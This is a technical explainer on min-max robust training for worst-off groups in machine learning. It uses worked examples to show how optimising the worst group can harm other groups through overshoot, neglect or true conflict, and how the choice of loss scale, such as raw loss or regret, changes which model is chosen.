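# Why optimising only the worst-off group can hurt another group: trade-offs in min-max robust training

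## Training for the worst-off group, and the objection to it

Min-max robust training fits a machine-learning model to data from several groups so that the group with the worst results does as well as possible. A group can be any set of cases whose results someone tracks separately, such as the patients of one hospital, the speakers of one dialect, one class of image, or one type of attack on a classifier. Ordinary training makes the model as accurate as possible over all cases together, so the model can score very well overall while failing a small group badly. Researchers turned to min-max training to prevent this, but lowering the error of the worst-off group can raise the error of another group. Sometimes this happens because no available model serves both groups better, and sometimes the increase benefits no one.

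### The average objective and the min-max objective

Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong a model is on a single case. For a model with parameters $\theta$, the group loss $L_g(\theta)$ is the mean of that number over the cases in group $g$. Lower is better. If $p_g$ stands for group $g$'s share of all cases, the average objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_g p_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

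and the min-max objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

The average objective is the mean loss over everyone, and statisticians call it empirical risk minimisation when they compute it on training data. The min-max objective uses only the largest group loss.

Suppose three hospitals will share a model that predicts which patients will need a long stay, and the developers must choose among three candidates. Hospital A treats 80% of the patients, and B and C treat 10% each.

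| | Loss at A (80%) | Loss at B (10%) | Loss at C (10%) | Average loss | Largest group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.60 |
| Model 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.225 | 0.40 |
| Model 3 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.235 | 0.40 |

Model 1 has the lowest average loss but also the highest single loss in the table, at hospital C, so developers who follow the min-max objective reject it. Models 2 and 3 have the same highest loss, 0.40, so the objective doesn't favour either, although patients at hospital B clearly do better under Model 2. Moving from Model 1 to Model 2 cuts the loss at C by a third but doubles the loss at A, where most of the patients are.

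Min-max training does not aim to equalise losses across groups. A model with a loss of 0.40 at every hospital would leave no hospital better off than Model 2 does. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) prove the general result that a model with equal losses for all groups never gives any group a lower loss than their min-max model does.

### How an average can fail a small group

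Hospital C does badly under Model 1 because the average gives hospital A eight times as much weight. Cutting the loss at A by 0.01 lowers the average by 0.008, while the same cut at C lowers it by 0.001. When reducing the loss at A raises it at C, minimising the average means accepting an increase at C of up to eight times the reduction at A.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "representation disparity" for high overall accuracy combined with low accuracy for a minority, as happens when speech recognisers work poorly on minority accents. In one of the paper's examples, every user belongs at one of two points on a line, −1 or 1. The system must choose a single point $\theta$, and each user's loss is their distance from it. If one group is even slightly larger, minimising the average loss puts $\theta$ exactly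 on that group's point. With a 90–10 split, the majority then has a loss of 0, the minority a loss of 2, and the average is 0.2. The min-max solution is $\theta = 0$, where everyone has a loss of 1. This halves the minority's loss but makes the average loss five times as large.

The disparity can also grow. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that users who get poor results are more likely to leave and that developers retrain on those who remain. In one of their simulations, two groups of 1,000 users each began with similarly high accuracy under the same classifier. Chance then made one group slightly smaller, the next round of average training favoured the larger group a little, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost vanished from the data.

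Another weakness is that the shares $p_g$ describe the training data, which may not match the people who will use the model. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, raise this problem for federated learning, in which many data holders, called clients, train one shared model without handing over their raw data. Whether a phone takes part may depend on whether it is charging or online. In their example, the training data come mostly from expensive phones, 70% of whose owners are technical users, but the model will mainly run on cheaper phones, where technical users are 5%. An average over the first population is a poor guide to the second. Changing the weights does not solve the problem. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, point out that weighting by the amount of data can favour the devices that hold most of it,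 and weighting all devices equally can favour the most common kind of device.

### Pareto optimality

Both objectives reduce a model's performance to one number. To compare models group by group, researchers use Pareto dominance, a concept from economics. A model $\theta'$ dominates $\theta$ if its loss is no higher for any group and is lower for at least one, that is, if $L_g(\theta') \le L_g(\theta)$ for every $g$, with strict inequality for some $g$. A model is Pareto optimal if no available model dominates it.

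In the hospital table, Model 2 dominates Model 3 because it has the same losses at A and C and a lower loss at B. Neither Model 1 nor Model 2 dominates the other, since A and B do better under Model 1 and C does better under Model 2. Both are therefore Pareto optimal among these three, but this depends on which models are available. If someone found a model with losses of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, it would dominate all three, and the apparent trade-off between A and C would turn out to be due to the lack of a better model.

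Martinez and colleagues describe a Pareto optimal model as one that does no unnecessary harm. Pareto optimality alone is a weak standard, because Model 1 meets it despite a loss of 0.60 at hospital C. They therefore choose, from among the Pareto optimal models, one whose largest group loss is smallest, which is Model 2 in the table.

The combination matters because minimising the largest group loss does not guarantee a Pareto optimal model, whereas minimising the average loss does, provided every group has some share of the cases. Any model that dominated the one with the lowest average would have a lower average still, which is impossible. Models 2 and 3 have the same largest group loss, but hospital B's loss is higher under Model 3.

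### A game between a learner and an opponent

Instead of fixing the groups' shares, one can let them vary. Take any weights $q_g$ that are zero or more and add up to one, and compute the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$. The largest value that any choice of weights can produce equals the largest group loss:

$$\max_{q} \sum_g q_g\, L_g(\theta) = \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

Minimising the worst-off group's loss also minimises the highest average loss that any mixture of the groups could produce. This is because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest entry, and it equals that entry when the worst-off group has all the weight. Model 2's highest loss is 0.40, at hospital C, so its average loss cannot exceed 0.40 for any mixture of patients from the three hospitals. For Model 1, the limit is 0.60. If developers do not know who will use a model, this limit may be more useful to them than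 an average over the wrong population.

The identity also makes training a game between a learner, who chooses $\theta$ to lower the weighted loss, and an opponent, whom Mohri and colleagues call nature, who chooses the weights to raise it. At equilibrium, neither can do better by changing only their own choice. In the example with users at −1 and 1, the equilibrium has $\theta = 0$ and weights of one half each, so the opponent need not put all the weight on one group.

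Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the game into a practical algorithm. Each round goes as follows:

1. Pick a group at random and draw one training example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by the exponential of a small constant times the loss on the example, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on that example, with a step in proportion to the group's new weight.

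Groups with high losses gain weight, which gives them more influence on the model. As their losses fall relative to those of other groups, weight shifts to those groups. The procedure's running time is within 5% of ordinary training's for the same number of passes over the data.

Sagawa and colleagues show that if the loss is convex in the parameters (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), the min-max model also minimises the weighted average loss for some set of weights. A developer who guessed those weights could train on the weighted average instead, but finding them generally means solving the min-max problem anyway. Without convexity, which neural networks lack, suitable weights may not exist. They give a counterexample with two data points, in which the min-max solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights leads to a model with a worst loss of 1.0.

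### Where the approach came from

Hashimoto and colleagues presented worst-case training as an application of John Rawls's theory of justice, treating predictive accuracy as the good to be distributed. Because they assumed that developers do not know who belongs to which group, their method minimises the worst loss over all populations within a set distance of the training data. This limits the loss of any group above a minimum size. They tested the method on a text autocomplete system, using survey answers from 1,000 paid participants to simulate users joining and leaving. For tweets in African-American English, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share of users who would stay rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for tweets in Standard American English.

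Mohri and colleagues brought the idea to federated learning with known groups. Their agnostic federated learning trains for the worst mixture of clients, and so for the worst single client. It is "agnostic" because it assumes nothing about the true mixture. To justify the method, they prove that minimising the average loss can leave the worst client worse off than min-max training would, by a fixed amount, however much data the clients have. The proof uses two clients of equal size that see the same single input. The right answer is always "yes" at client 1 and "yes" half the time at client 2, and the model can only state one probability of "yes". The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. Minimising the average loss gives a probability of 3/4, with a loss of 0.29 for client 1 and 0.84 for client 2. The min-max objective gives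 1/2, with a loss of 0.69 for both. This lowers client 2's loss by 0.14, as the proof requires, but more than doubles client 1's.

Their experiments show the same trade-off on real data. One task was to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the groups were the 413 people with a doctorate and the 32,148 without one. Compared with average training, agnostic training raised accuracy for people with doctorates from 69.6% to 71.5% and lowered it for everyone else from 82.2% to 80.2%. The trade-off was starker for a language model trained on newspaper text and film dialogue. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, fell from 97 to 86 on the newspaper text but rose from 62.5 to 78.5 on the dialogue.

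The third experiment, on three kinds of clothing, had better results. Accuracy on shirts, the hardest class, rose from 71.2% to 74.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 81.8% to 82.3%. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points on T-shirts and 0.2 on pullovers, but results for each class varied by four to eight points, so these losses are weak evidence of harm.

Sagawa and colleagues applied the approach to large neural networks under the name group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), building on work by Hu and colleagues on changes in labels and by Oren and colleagues on changes in data sources. They were more concerned with shortcuts than with demographic fairness. In one of their datasets, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A network can do well on average by relying on the background, but it then fails on those rare pictures.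 Treating them as a separate group makes these errors count in training even though the pictures are few.

### The objection

Researchers soon raised concerns about focusing on a single group. Li and colleagues called the agnostic objective "rigid" because it serves only the worst-performing device, and noted that nobody had tried it on more than two or three devices. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, favour the min-max approach but acknowledge that if one group is so hard to learn that its loss is the largest under every model, training will focus on that group alone. They suggest mixing each group's data with data from the whole population to reduce this effect.

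Cui, Pan and colleagues (2021) put the objection most sharply in *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning*, written with cases such as hospitals training a shared model in mind. They write that in agnostic federated learning, "focusing on the single worst objective can cause another client to perform worse". They also warn of "unnecessary harm to other clients", since the other losses could still fall after the worst one has stopped falling. They add that directly minimising whichever loss is currently largest can push another loss even higher, and they replace the maximum with a smooth approximation that includes every client.

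These claims need different evidence. Another client can end up worse off than under average training, as happens in both Mohri and colleagues' two-client proof and their census experiment. But that client's higher loss may be an unavoidable result of helping the worst-off client. The claim that the harm is unnecessary is stronger, because it means that another model would have served the other clients better without hurting the worst-off one. The warning about pushing another loss higher is about what happens during training, and it could be true of a single step even if the final model is sound.

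In response to the stronger charge, defenders of min-max training can cite Abernethy and colleagues, who state that the method worsens a group's results only if doing so improves those of the worst group. Mohri and colleagues make a similar claim. This holds for Model 2 in the hospital table, which is both min-max and Pareto optimal, but not for Model 3, which meets the min-max objective equally well and leaves hospital B with 0.10 more loss than necessary. The objective therefore permits unnecessary harm. Because the table's figures are invented, they cannot show whether training in practice produces models like Model 3.

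Cui and colleagues do not settle this either. Their main text asserts the objection without proving it. Their appendix proves that, under their fairness constraints, there is always a model that is both min-max optimal and Pareto optimal, and that their own training procedure converges. Neither proof addresses how often ordinary min-max training hurts another client, how large the harm is, or whether a smooth maximum prevents it.

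## How another group gets hurt

Min-max training can leave a group's loss higher than it could have been, for three reasons. In overshoot, a training step lowers the worst group's loss but is so large that it raises another group's loss above the first group's. In neglect, a group's loss stays higher than necessary because it is never the largest, and the objective depends only on the largest loss. In true conflict, no available model lowers the worst group's loss without raising another group's. Developers can fix overshoot and neglect without raising the worst-off group's loss. True conflict comes from the data and the set of available models, so better training will not remove it.

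Cui and colleagues warned of both overshoot and neglect, though not under those names. All three causes appear in a small example with two groups and one parameter:

$$L_A(\theta) = (\theta - 1)^2, \qquad L_B(\theta) = (\theta + 1)^2.$$

This is the earlier case of users at two points on a line, with squared distance as the loss. We can think of $\theta$ as the model's answer to a question that looks the same in both groups, but the right answer is 1 in group A and −1 in group B. The min-max solution is again $\theta = 0$, where both groups have a loss of 1.

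### A limit on the harm

However badly a group fares, an exact min-max solution cannot leave it worse off than the worst-off group was before. Let $\theta_0$ be the old model and $\theta^*$ the exact solution. For every group $g$,

$$L_g(\theta^*) \le \max_h L_h(\theta^*) \le \max_h L_h(\theta_0).$$

The first inequality holds because no group's loss exceeds the largest one. The second holds because $\theta^*$ has the smallest possible largest loss, and $\theta_0$ was one of the candidates. A group's loss can therefore rise by at most the gap between its old loss and the old worst loss, so the losses of the groups that the old model served best can rise the most. For example, if the old model was $\theta = -0.8$, group A had a loss of 3.24 and group B a loss of 0.04. B's loss could then rise by at most 3.20, and it actually rises by 0.96, to 1.

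The bound applies only if the new training can return the old model, which it cannot do if developers have since switched to a smaller network or dropped an input. It covers each group's mean loss, so a single person can still fare worse than anyone did before. It also covers only training loss, and a model that has overfitted a small group can do far worse on new cases from that group.

Most importantly, the solution must be exact. If training ends with a worst loss $\varepsilon$ above the minimum, a group can end up above the old worst loss only if $\varepsilon$ is larger than the improvement that was available. This is unlikely when the old model was very unequal, but can easily happen when it was nearly balanced. At $\theta = 0.1$, the worst loss is 1.21 and the minimum is 1, so any $\varepsilon$ above 0.21 raises the worst loss above its old value.

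### Overshoot

Suppose training starts at $\theta = 0.1$ and each step uses only the group with the larger current loss. At this point that is group B, and the gradient of its loss (here, the slope) is 2.2. Each step subtracts the step size times the slope from $\theta$. With a step size of 0.25, $\theta$ falls by 0.55 to $-0.45$, well past the balanced point at 0.

| Step | θ | Loss at A | Loss at B | Next step trains on |
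|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.81 | 1.21 | B |
| 1 | −0.450 | 2.10 | 0.30 | A |
| 2 | 0.275 | 0.53 | 1.63 | B |
| 3 | −0.363 | 1.86 | 0.41 | A |
| 4 | 0.319 | 0.46 | 1.74 | B |
| Late, even | 0.333 | 0.44 | 1.78 | B |
| Late, odd | −0.333 | 1.78 | 0.44 | A |

The first step raises the worst loss from 1.21 to 2.10. Training then settles into a cycle between $\theta = 1/3$ and $\theta = -1/3$, where the worst loss is 1.78, although a worst loss of 1 is attainable. Every later model has a higher worst loss than the initial model.

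The same step size works well when $\theta$ is further from 0. For example, a step from $\theta = 0.8$ cuts the worst loss from 3.24 to 1.21. For a step size $\alpha$, the cycle lies at $\pm\,\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, and a step raises the worst loss whenever $\theta$ is closer to 0 than that. A step size of 0.05 shrinks the cycle to about ±0.05 and the worst loss to 1.11, but no constant step size eliminates the cycle.

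The cause is the kink in the maximum where the two groups tie. Near the minimum of a smooth function, steps shrink on their own because the slope approaches zero, but at a kink the slope stays steep on both sides. Boyd and Mutapcic (2008), in *Subgradient Methods*, describe a general method for minimising convex functions with kinks. For a maximum, the method follows the gradient of any term that is currently largest. They stress that it is "not a descent method", since the function's value can rise and often does. At an exact tie, such as $\theta = 0$ here, a step on either group's gradient raises the maximum, however small the step.

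For convex losses, their notes also give a fix. With a constant step size, the best model found only gets within some distance of the optimum. It reaches the optimum in the limit if the step sizes shrink towards zero while their sum grows without limit. The sum must grow without limit so that training can still reach a distant solution before the steps become tiny. In the example, dividing 0.25 by the step number (0.25, 0.125, 0.083 and so on) brings the worst loss to 1.03 after ten steps.

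Two other safeguards add little computation. Boyd and Mutapcic mention the common practice of keeping the best model found so far. This prevents harm but does not guarantee progress, and with the constant step size in the table it would return the starting model. Abernethy and colleagues instead return the average of the parameters over all steps, and the average of 1/3 and −1/3 is 0, the exact solution. Their proof assumes convex losses and a step size that is set smaller for longer planned training. Averaging may still help with a neural network, but the proof does not cover that case.

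Small steps are slow, however. By Boyd and Mutapcic's bound, guaranteeing a thousandfold reduction in the initial uncertainty about the optimum takes at least a million steps. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) reports that, in the worst case for convex problems, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps with the hard maximum and $1/\varepsilon$ with a smooth function. This is one reason to replace the maximum with a smooth function. Park, Vlaski and Hanzo (2025), in *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization*, attribute the slowness mainly to discarding the gradients of the groups that are not currently worst. When they ran the hard maximum on two non-convex losses much like A and B, it oscillated around the min-max solution. In their larger trials, the number of steps it needed scaled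 poorly with the number of objectives.

Their own method avoids the oscillation by making all the (weighted) losses equal. This suits two groups in conflict, but it can harm a third group whose loss could be low without raising the others' losses, because the method would have to raise that group's loss to match.

Overshoot comes from a particular way of training and is not inevitable under the min-max objective. The group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues shifts weight between groups gradually instead of jumping between them. In a noise-free version with the same start, the same step size and a constant of 0.5 governing the weights, the first step takes $\theta$ almost exactly to 0. After that, the worst loss never again exceeds 1.11, and the remaining swings die out.

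When training overshoots, a plot of each group's loss shows two or more curves that keep crossing, with one peaking as another dips. The largest loss fluctuates above some level without reaching it. To check, one can resume training from the same saved model with a much smaller step size. If the peaks come down for all groups, the original step size caused the overshoot.

### Neglect

We now add a group C with its own parameter, $\varphi$, and a loss of $(\varphi - 0.9)^2$. If $\varphi$ starts at 0, C's loss is 0.81. The larger of A's and B's losses is never below 1, so C is never the worst-off group, and training on the maximum never changes $\varphi$, even with a smaller step size. Setting $\varphi = 0.9$ would cut C's loss to 0 without changing A's or B's loss, but when $\theta = 0$, the min-max objective is the same for every value of $\varphi$ from −0.1 to 1.9.

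C is no worse off than at the start, but average training would have reduced its loss to 0. By choosing the min-max objective, the developers have left C's loss 0.81 higher than that without benefiting any other group.

In real models, groups share most of their parameters, so the effects of neglect are less clear-cut and sometimes more damaging. *Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) describes a test with three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples. The same simple rule determined the label in every group, but 20% of the training labels in the first group were flipped. No linear classifier could fit the flipped labels, so that group's loss stayed the highest and group DRO trained on it alone. It ignored the other two groups, which had clean examples of the rule the model had to learn. The worst group's test loss was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for a method that used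 all the groups. Neglect also hurt the group with the highest loss here, because training on the neglected groups would have lowered the worst loss too.

A group may be neglected if its weight is close to zero and its loss stays below the maximum, either flat or drifting as shared parameters move. But the group may also already have the lowest loss that its data allow. A short trial can distinguish the two cases by training on that group for a while and monitoring the other groups' losses. If the group's loss drops while the worst loss stays where it was, the group was neglected. The remedy is to give every group some weight throughout training, as Abernethy and colleagues do by blending in data from the whole population, or to add a second stage of training that improves the other groups while holding the worst loss fixed.

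### True conflict

In the earlier example with groups A and B, if B makes up 90% of the cases, the average objective is $0.1(\theta-1)^2 + 0.9(\theta+1)^2$, which is smallest at $\theta = -0.8$.

| | θ | Loss at A (10%) | Loss at B (90%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average objective | −0.8 | 3.24 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Min-max objective | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Moving from the first model to the second cuts A's loss by more than two thirds and multiplies B's by 25. This happens even though training has worked correctly, because every increase in $\theta$ between −1 and 1 helps A and hurts B. Every model in that range is therefore Pareto optimal. Outside the range, moving $\theta$ towards it helps both groups. At $\theta = 2$, for example, A has a loss of 1 and B a loss of 9, and lowering $\theta$ reduces both losses until $\theta$ reaches 1.

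Martinez and colleagues found a large trade-off of this kind in intensive care records. Their model predicted from clinical notes whether a patient would die, and they formed eight groups by age, ethnicity and outcome. A model trained to minimise average loss was right for 89.5% of patients overall but only 19.0% in the worst-off group. Their min-max method raised the worst group's accuracy to 72.6% and lowered overall accuracy to 76.2%. Defining the groups partly by outcome made some conflict almost certain. When patients' notes leave the outcome in doubt, predicting a higher risk of death reduces the loss for those who die and increases it for those who survive.

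The trade-off nearly disappeared when the task was to predict income and the groups were men and women. With a linear model, accuracy for men, the worse-off group, rose from 80.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy for women fell from 92.3% to 91.9%. Results varied by about 0.4 points between runs, so the fall for women is hard to distinguish from chance.

We cannot tell from measured trades like these how much of the loss was unavoidable. A trained network is rarely the best available model, so part of the 13-point drop in intensive care could be due to overshoot, neglect or undertraining. Showing a true conflict would require ruling out every better model, which is possible in a one-parameter example but usually impossible in practice.

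Developers can see the worst group's loss fall smoothly as another group's rises, until both level off, often at the same value. Smaller steps and longer training do not change the curves, and no other adjustment to training removes the trade-off. Developers can accept it, choose a less extreme point between the two models, or enlarge the set of available models with better inputs or a bigger network.

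### Gradient conflict

Researchers often look for conflict between groups in the gradients, which they can compute at every step. With many parameters, a group's gradient $g_i$ is the direction in which its loss rises fastest. A small step of size $\alpha$ that trains on group $j$ alone changes group $i$'s loss by approximately

$$-\alpha\, g_i \cdot g_j.$$

Training on group $j$ also helps group $i$ if the inner product of their gradients, $g_i \cdot g_j$, is positive, but hurts $i$ if it is negative, in which case the gradients conflict. Many papers report the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which has the same sign but does not depend on their lengths.

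At $\theta = 0.1$ the gradients of A and B are −1.8 and 2.2, and their product is −3.96. The formula predicts that a step of 0.25 on group B will raise A's loss by 0.99. The true rise is 1.29 because the formula leaves out the curvature of the loss, which matters for large steps.

Even when two groups' gradients conflict, a single step can sometimes lower both groups' losses. Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradients are $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Their inner product is −1, so a step on group 1 raises group 2's loss as fast as it lowers group 1's. But a mixture of 60% of the first gradient and 40% of the second is $(0.2, 0.4)$, and a small step against that direction lowers both losses at the same rate. This mixture is the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. *GRAIN* (Bui, Yao and Wang, 2026) trains with such mixtures and proves that the shortest one never has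 a negative inner product with any group's gradient, so to a first approximation a step against it raises no group's loss.

Their measurements also show that gradients can conflict without any disagreement between groups. They trained a language model twice to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed, and split each batch of examples into two halves at random. The halves came from the same data, so no true conflict existed between them. In the run that failed, with 52.7% accuracy, the halves still had opposing gradients and a small combined gradient in 43.2% of steps. In the run that succeeded, with 84.5% accuracy, this happened in 12.4% of steps.

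When the shortest mixture has length zero, no small step helps every group. This happens at $\theta = 0.1$, where weights of 0.55 on A and 0.45 on B give a mixture of length zero. Training by shortest mixtures would stop there, with a worst loss of 1.21. It would hurt no group, but it would not reach the min-max solution. It would also leave out group C, since the mixture has length zero even with no weight on C. The method guards against harm to first order, but it does not aim to help the worst-off group or to make every improvement that hurts no other group.

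In its basic form, Piratla and colleagues' method instead scores each group by the sum of its gradient's inner products with the gradients of all groups, including its own, and trains on the group with the highest score. With $\theta = 0.1$ and $\varphi = 0$, the scores are −0.72 for A, 0.88 for B and 3.24 for C, so it trains on C first. This corrects the neglect, but the method lowers the average loss over groups, and that average can fall while the worst loss rises.

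### When groups do not conflict

A and B conflict because the model must give one answer to inputs that look alike, while the right answers differ. Martinez and colleagues turn this into a general result for models that predict probabilities. Let $p(y \mid x, a)$ be the true probabilities of the labels for someone in group $a$ with features $x$, and let $h(x)$ be the model's prediction. If the loss is the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome, then group $a$'s loss is the sum of two parts:

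$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \text{outcome} - p(y \mid x,a)\rVert^2}_{\text{uncertainty within the group}} \; + \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(y \mid x,a) - h(x)\rVert^2}_{\text{cost of sharing a model}}.$$

The averages are over the group's members. No model can reduce the first part, so conflict between groups can arise only through the second part, and it disappears in two situations.

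The min-max and average objectives need not conflict when one model can give each group the lowest loss that any model could achieve for it. This can happen in two ways. First, the label's probabilities given the features may be the same for every group, so the same $h(x)$ is right for everyone. Second, the model may be able to identify a case's group from the features and give each group its own best prediction. If the inputs in the example included a group marker, the model could predict 1 for A and −1 for B, and both losses would be 0.

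Equal losses do not follow, because one group's outcomes may be more uncertain than another's.

The result assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Piratla and colleagues also tested a restricted model on three groups. The line separating the two labels was rotated by 30 degrees from the first group to the second and by another 30 from the second to the third. The model had to use one straight line for all three, so it could not fit every group, and the best compromise was the middle group's line. Group DRO put its weight on the two outer groups, one of which had only two training examples, and ended with a worst test loss of 0.77. Piratla and colleagues' own method trained mostly on the middle group and reached 0.59, so part of the measured harm came from how the model was trained, even though the groups truly conflicted.

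A model's size also limits what it can learn. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model that has room for a fixed number of features. When trained to minimise average loss, the model keeps the features with the largest product of task frequency and importance. Suppose a common task (90% of cases) and a rare one (10%) each need a main feature, which adds 1 to the task's loss if left out, and a minor feature, which adds 0.25. The products are 0.9 and 0.225 for the common task, and 0.1 and 0.025 for the rare one. A model with room for two features therefore keeps both of the common task's features, giving losses of 0 on the common task and 1.25 on the rare one. The min-max solution keeps each task's main feature instead, which lowers the rare task's loss to 0.25 but raises the common task's loss to 0.25. A model with room for four features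 can keep them all, so both losses are 0 and there is no trade-off.

They then trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with a rare artificial task mixed in, using the average objective. In a set of neurons important for the task, they measured the cosine between the gradient from the ordinary text and the direction that matters for the task. It was 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, in the 20-million-parameter model and practically zero in the 1-billion-parameter one. Small models learned a little each time the rare task appeared and lost it before the task appeared again.

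A larger model does not always reduce interference. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that the gradients for different prompts interfered about as severely in an 8-billion-parameter Llama language model as in a smaller one. The interference was strongest in the first layers. These measurements concern different prompts rather than a rare task, so they do not contradict Huang and colleagues, but developers should measure interference in their own model before counting on a larger one to remove it.

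### Telling the causes apart in noisy training

The example uses exact losses, but in practice developers estimate each group's loss from a few cases per step, so noise can look like overshoot or neglect.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, used group DRO to train a small language model to imitate three specialist models, one each for mathematics, code and following instructions. Each domain was a group, and the loss measured how far the small model's next-word predictions were from the specialist's. The worst domain changed 52 times in 145 steps. Many of these changes may have been measurement errors rather than overshoot, because, leaving aside sudden spikes, the gap between the worst and second-worst domains was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise in 54% of steps.

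Using more cases per group or averaging losses over time can reduce this kind of noise. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026), which applies min-max training to image generators and language models, picks the worst group by a moving average of each group's loss, because a single batch may contain few cases from the group that is doing badly. But averaging can make real overshoot worse. In the earlier example with $\theta = 0.1$ and a step size of 0.25, suppose the moving averages start at the groups' initial losses and give 90% of the weight to the past. After the first step, group A has the larger loss, 2.10, but B still has the larger average, so the second step trains on B again and A's loss rises to 2.98. Checking whether the crossings exceed the noise helps in choosing between averaging and smaller steps.

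Neglect can also start with a single bad measurement. In the run that Chen and colleagues recorded, the loss on code jumped to about 30 times its usual level within a dozen steps. The weight on code rose from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high until the end, although code was no longer the worst domain. Group DRO updates its weights by multiplying them, so the log of the ratio between two groups' weights is a running sum of all the past differences in their losses. A spike stays in that sum permanently, and only higher losses in the other domains can offset it. Chen and colleagues therefore limit the size of spikes and recompute the weights from recent losses at each update.

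In a variant that used the raw losses, all the training eventually went to code. The instruction-following domain had fallen furthest from its own best level but got almost no protection, because losses measured against different specialists are on different scales.

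## Choosing the scale on which groups are compared

Developers have to decide how to measure each group's results before they can identify the worst-off group, and that choice affects how much the other groups lose.

Suppose groups A and B share a model with one parameter, and their losses are

$$L_A(\theta) = 0.6 + (\theta - 1)^2, \qquad L_B(\theta) = 0.1 + \theta^2.$$

The constants are the lowest losses any available model can give each group. A's constant is higher, perhaps because its outcomes are harder to predict. A group's regret is its loss minus its lowest possible loss. At $\theta = 0.6$, A is worse off when measured by loss (0.76 versus 0.46 for B), but B is worse off when measured by regret (0.36 versus 0.16 for A).

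The min-max objective gives $\theta = 0.75$ on raw loss, where both groups have a loss of 0.6625. On regret, it gives $\theta = 0.5$, where A has a loss of 0.85 and B a loss of 0.35. B's loss is nearly twice as high with raw loss as with regret because raw loss includes errors on A that no model can remove. If A's lowest possible loss were 1.1, min-max training on regret would still choose $\theta = 0.5$, but on raw loss it would choose $\theta = 1$, the best model for A alone. B's loss would then be 1.10, although its lowest possible loss is 0.10.

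Two other scales start from a baseline, such as an older model. One measures how far each group's loss has fallen from the baseline. The other, relative improvement, divides that gain by the largest gain the group could have had. If the baseline is $\theta = 2$, A starts with a loss of 1.60 and can gain at most 1, while B starts at 4.10 and can gain 4. The four scales then lead to four different models:

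| Scale | θ | Loss at A | Loss at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Regret | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Gain over the baseline | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Relative improvement | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

All four are Pareto optimal, so better training cannot settle the choice between them.

### Raw loss and regret

Comparing groups by raw loss is appropriate when a unit of loss does the same harm in every group. For example, a wrong diagnosis does a patient no less harm because the case was difficult. Moral arguments for prioritising the worst off are also usually about how badly off people are, not how much better off they could have been. Finally, raw loss requires no baseline and no estimate of the lowest loss achievable for each group.

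Its weakness is that noise counts as disadvantage. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimising the largest regret instead:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \big[L_g(\theta) - L_g^*\big],$$

where $L_g^*$ is the lowest loss any available model could give group $g$. In one of their examples, the outcome is always 0.1 in the first group, and 0 or 1 with equal probability in the second. The model must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for everyone, and the loss is the squared error. Predicting 0.3 gives losses of 0.04 and 0.29, and predicting 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. Min-max training on raw loss chooses 0.6, which lowers the second group's loss by 0.03 and raises the first group's by 0.21. Yet even the ideal prediction for the second group, 0.5, would leave it with a loss of 0.25. Minimising the largest regret leads to 0.3.

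They also give an example in which regret does worse. Three models are available, with these losses (the third model's loss in group 1 need only be slightly above 0.50):

| | Loss in group 1 | Loss in group 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Second model | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Third model | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Minimising the largest regret selects the second model, which lowers group 1's loss by just 0.01 compared with the third and raises group 2's by 0.50. Minimising the largest raw loss selects the third, which Agarwal and Zhang call "arguably the right choice". Minimising regret works badly here because group 1 can reach a loss of 0 only with a model that fails group 2. Group 1's regret is therefore high under any reasonable compromise, and small changes in it determine which model is selected.

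Switching to regret takes only a small change to group DRO. Developers train a reference model for each group and subtract its loss from the group's current loss before updating the group weights. The subtraction changes these weights but not any group's gradient.

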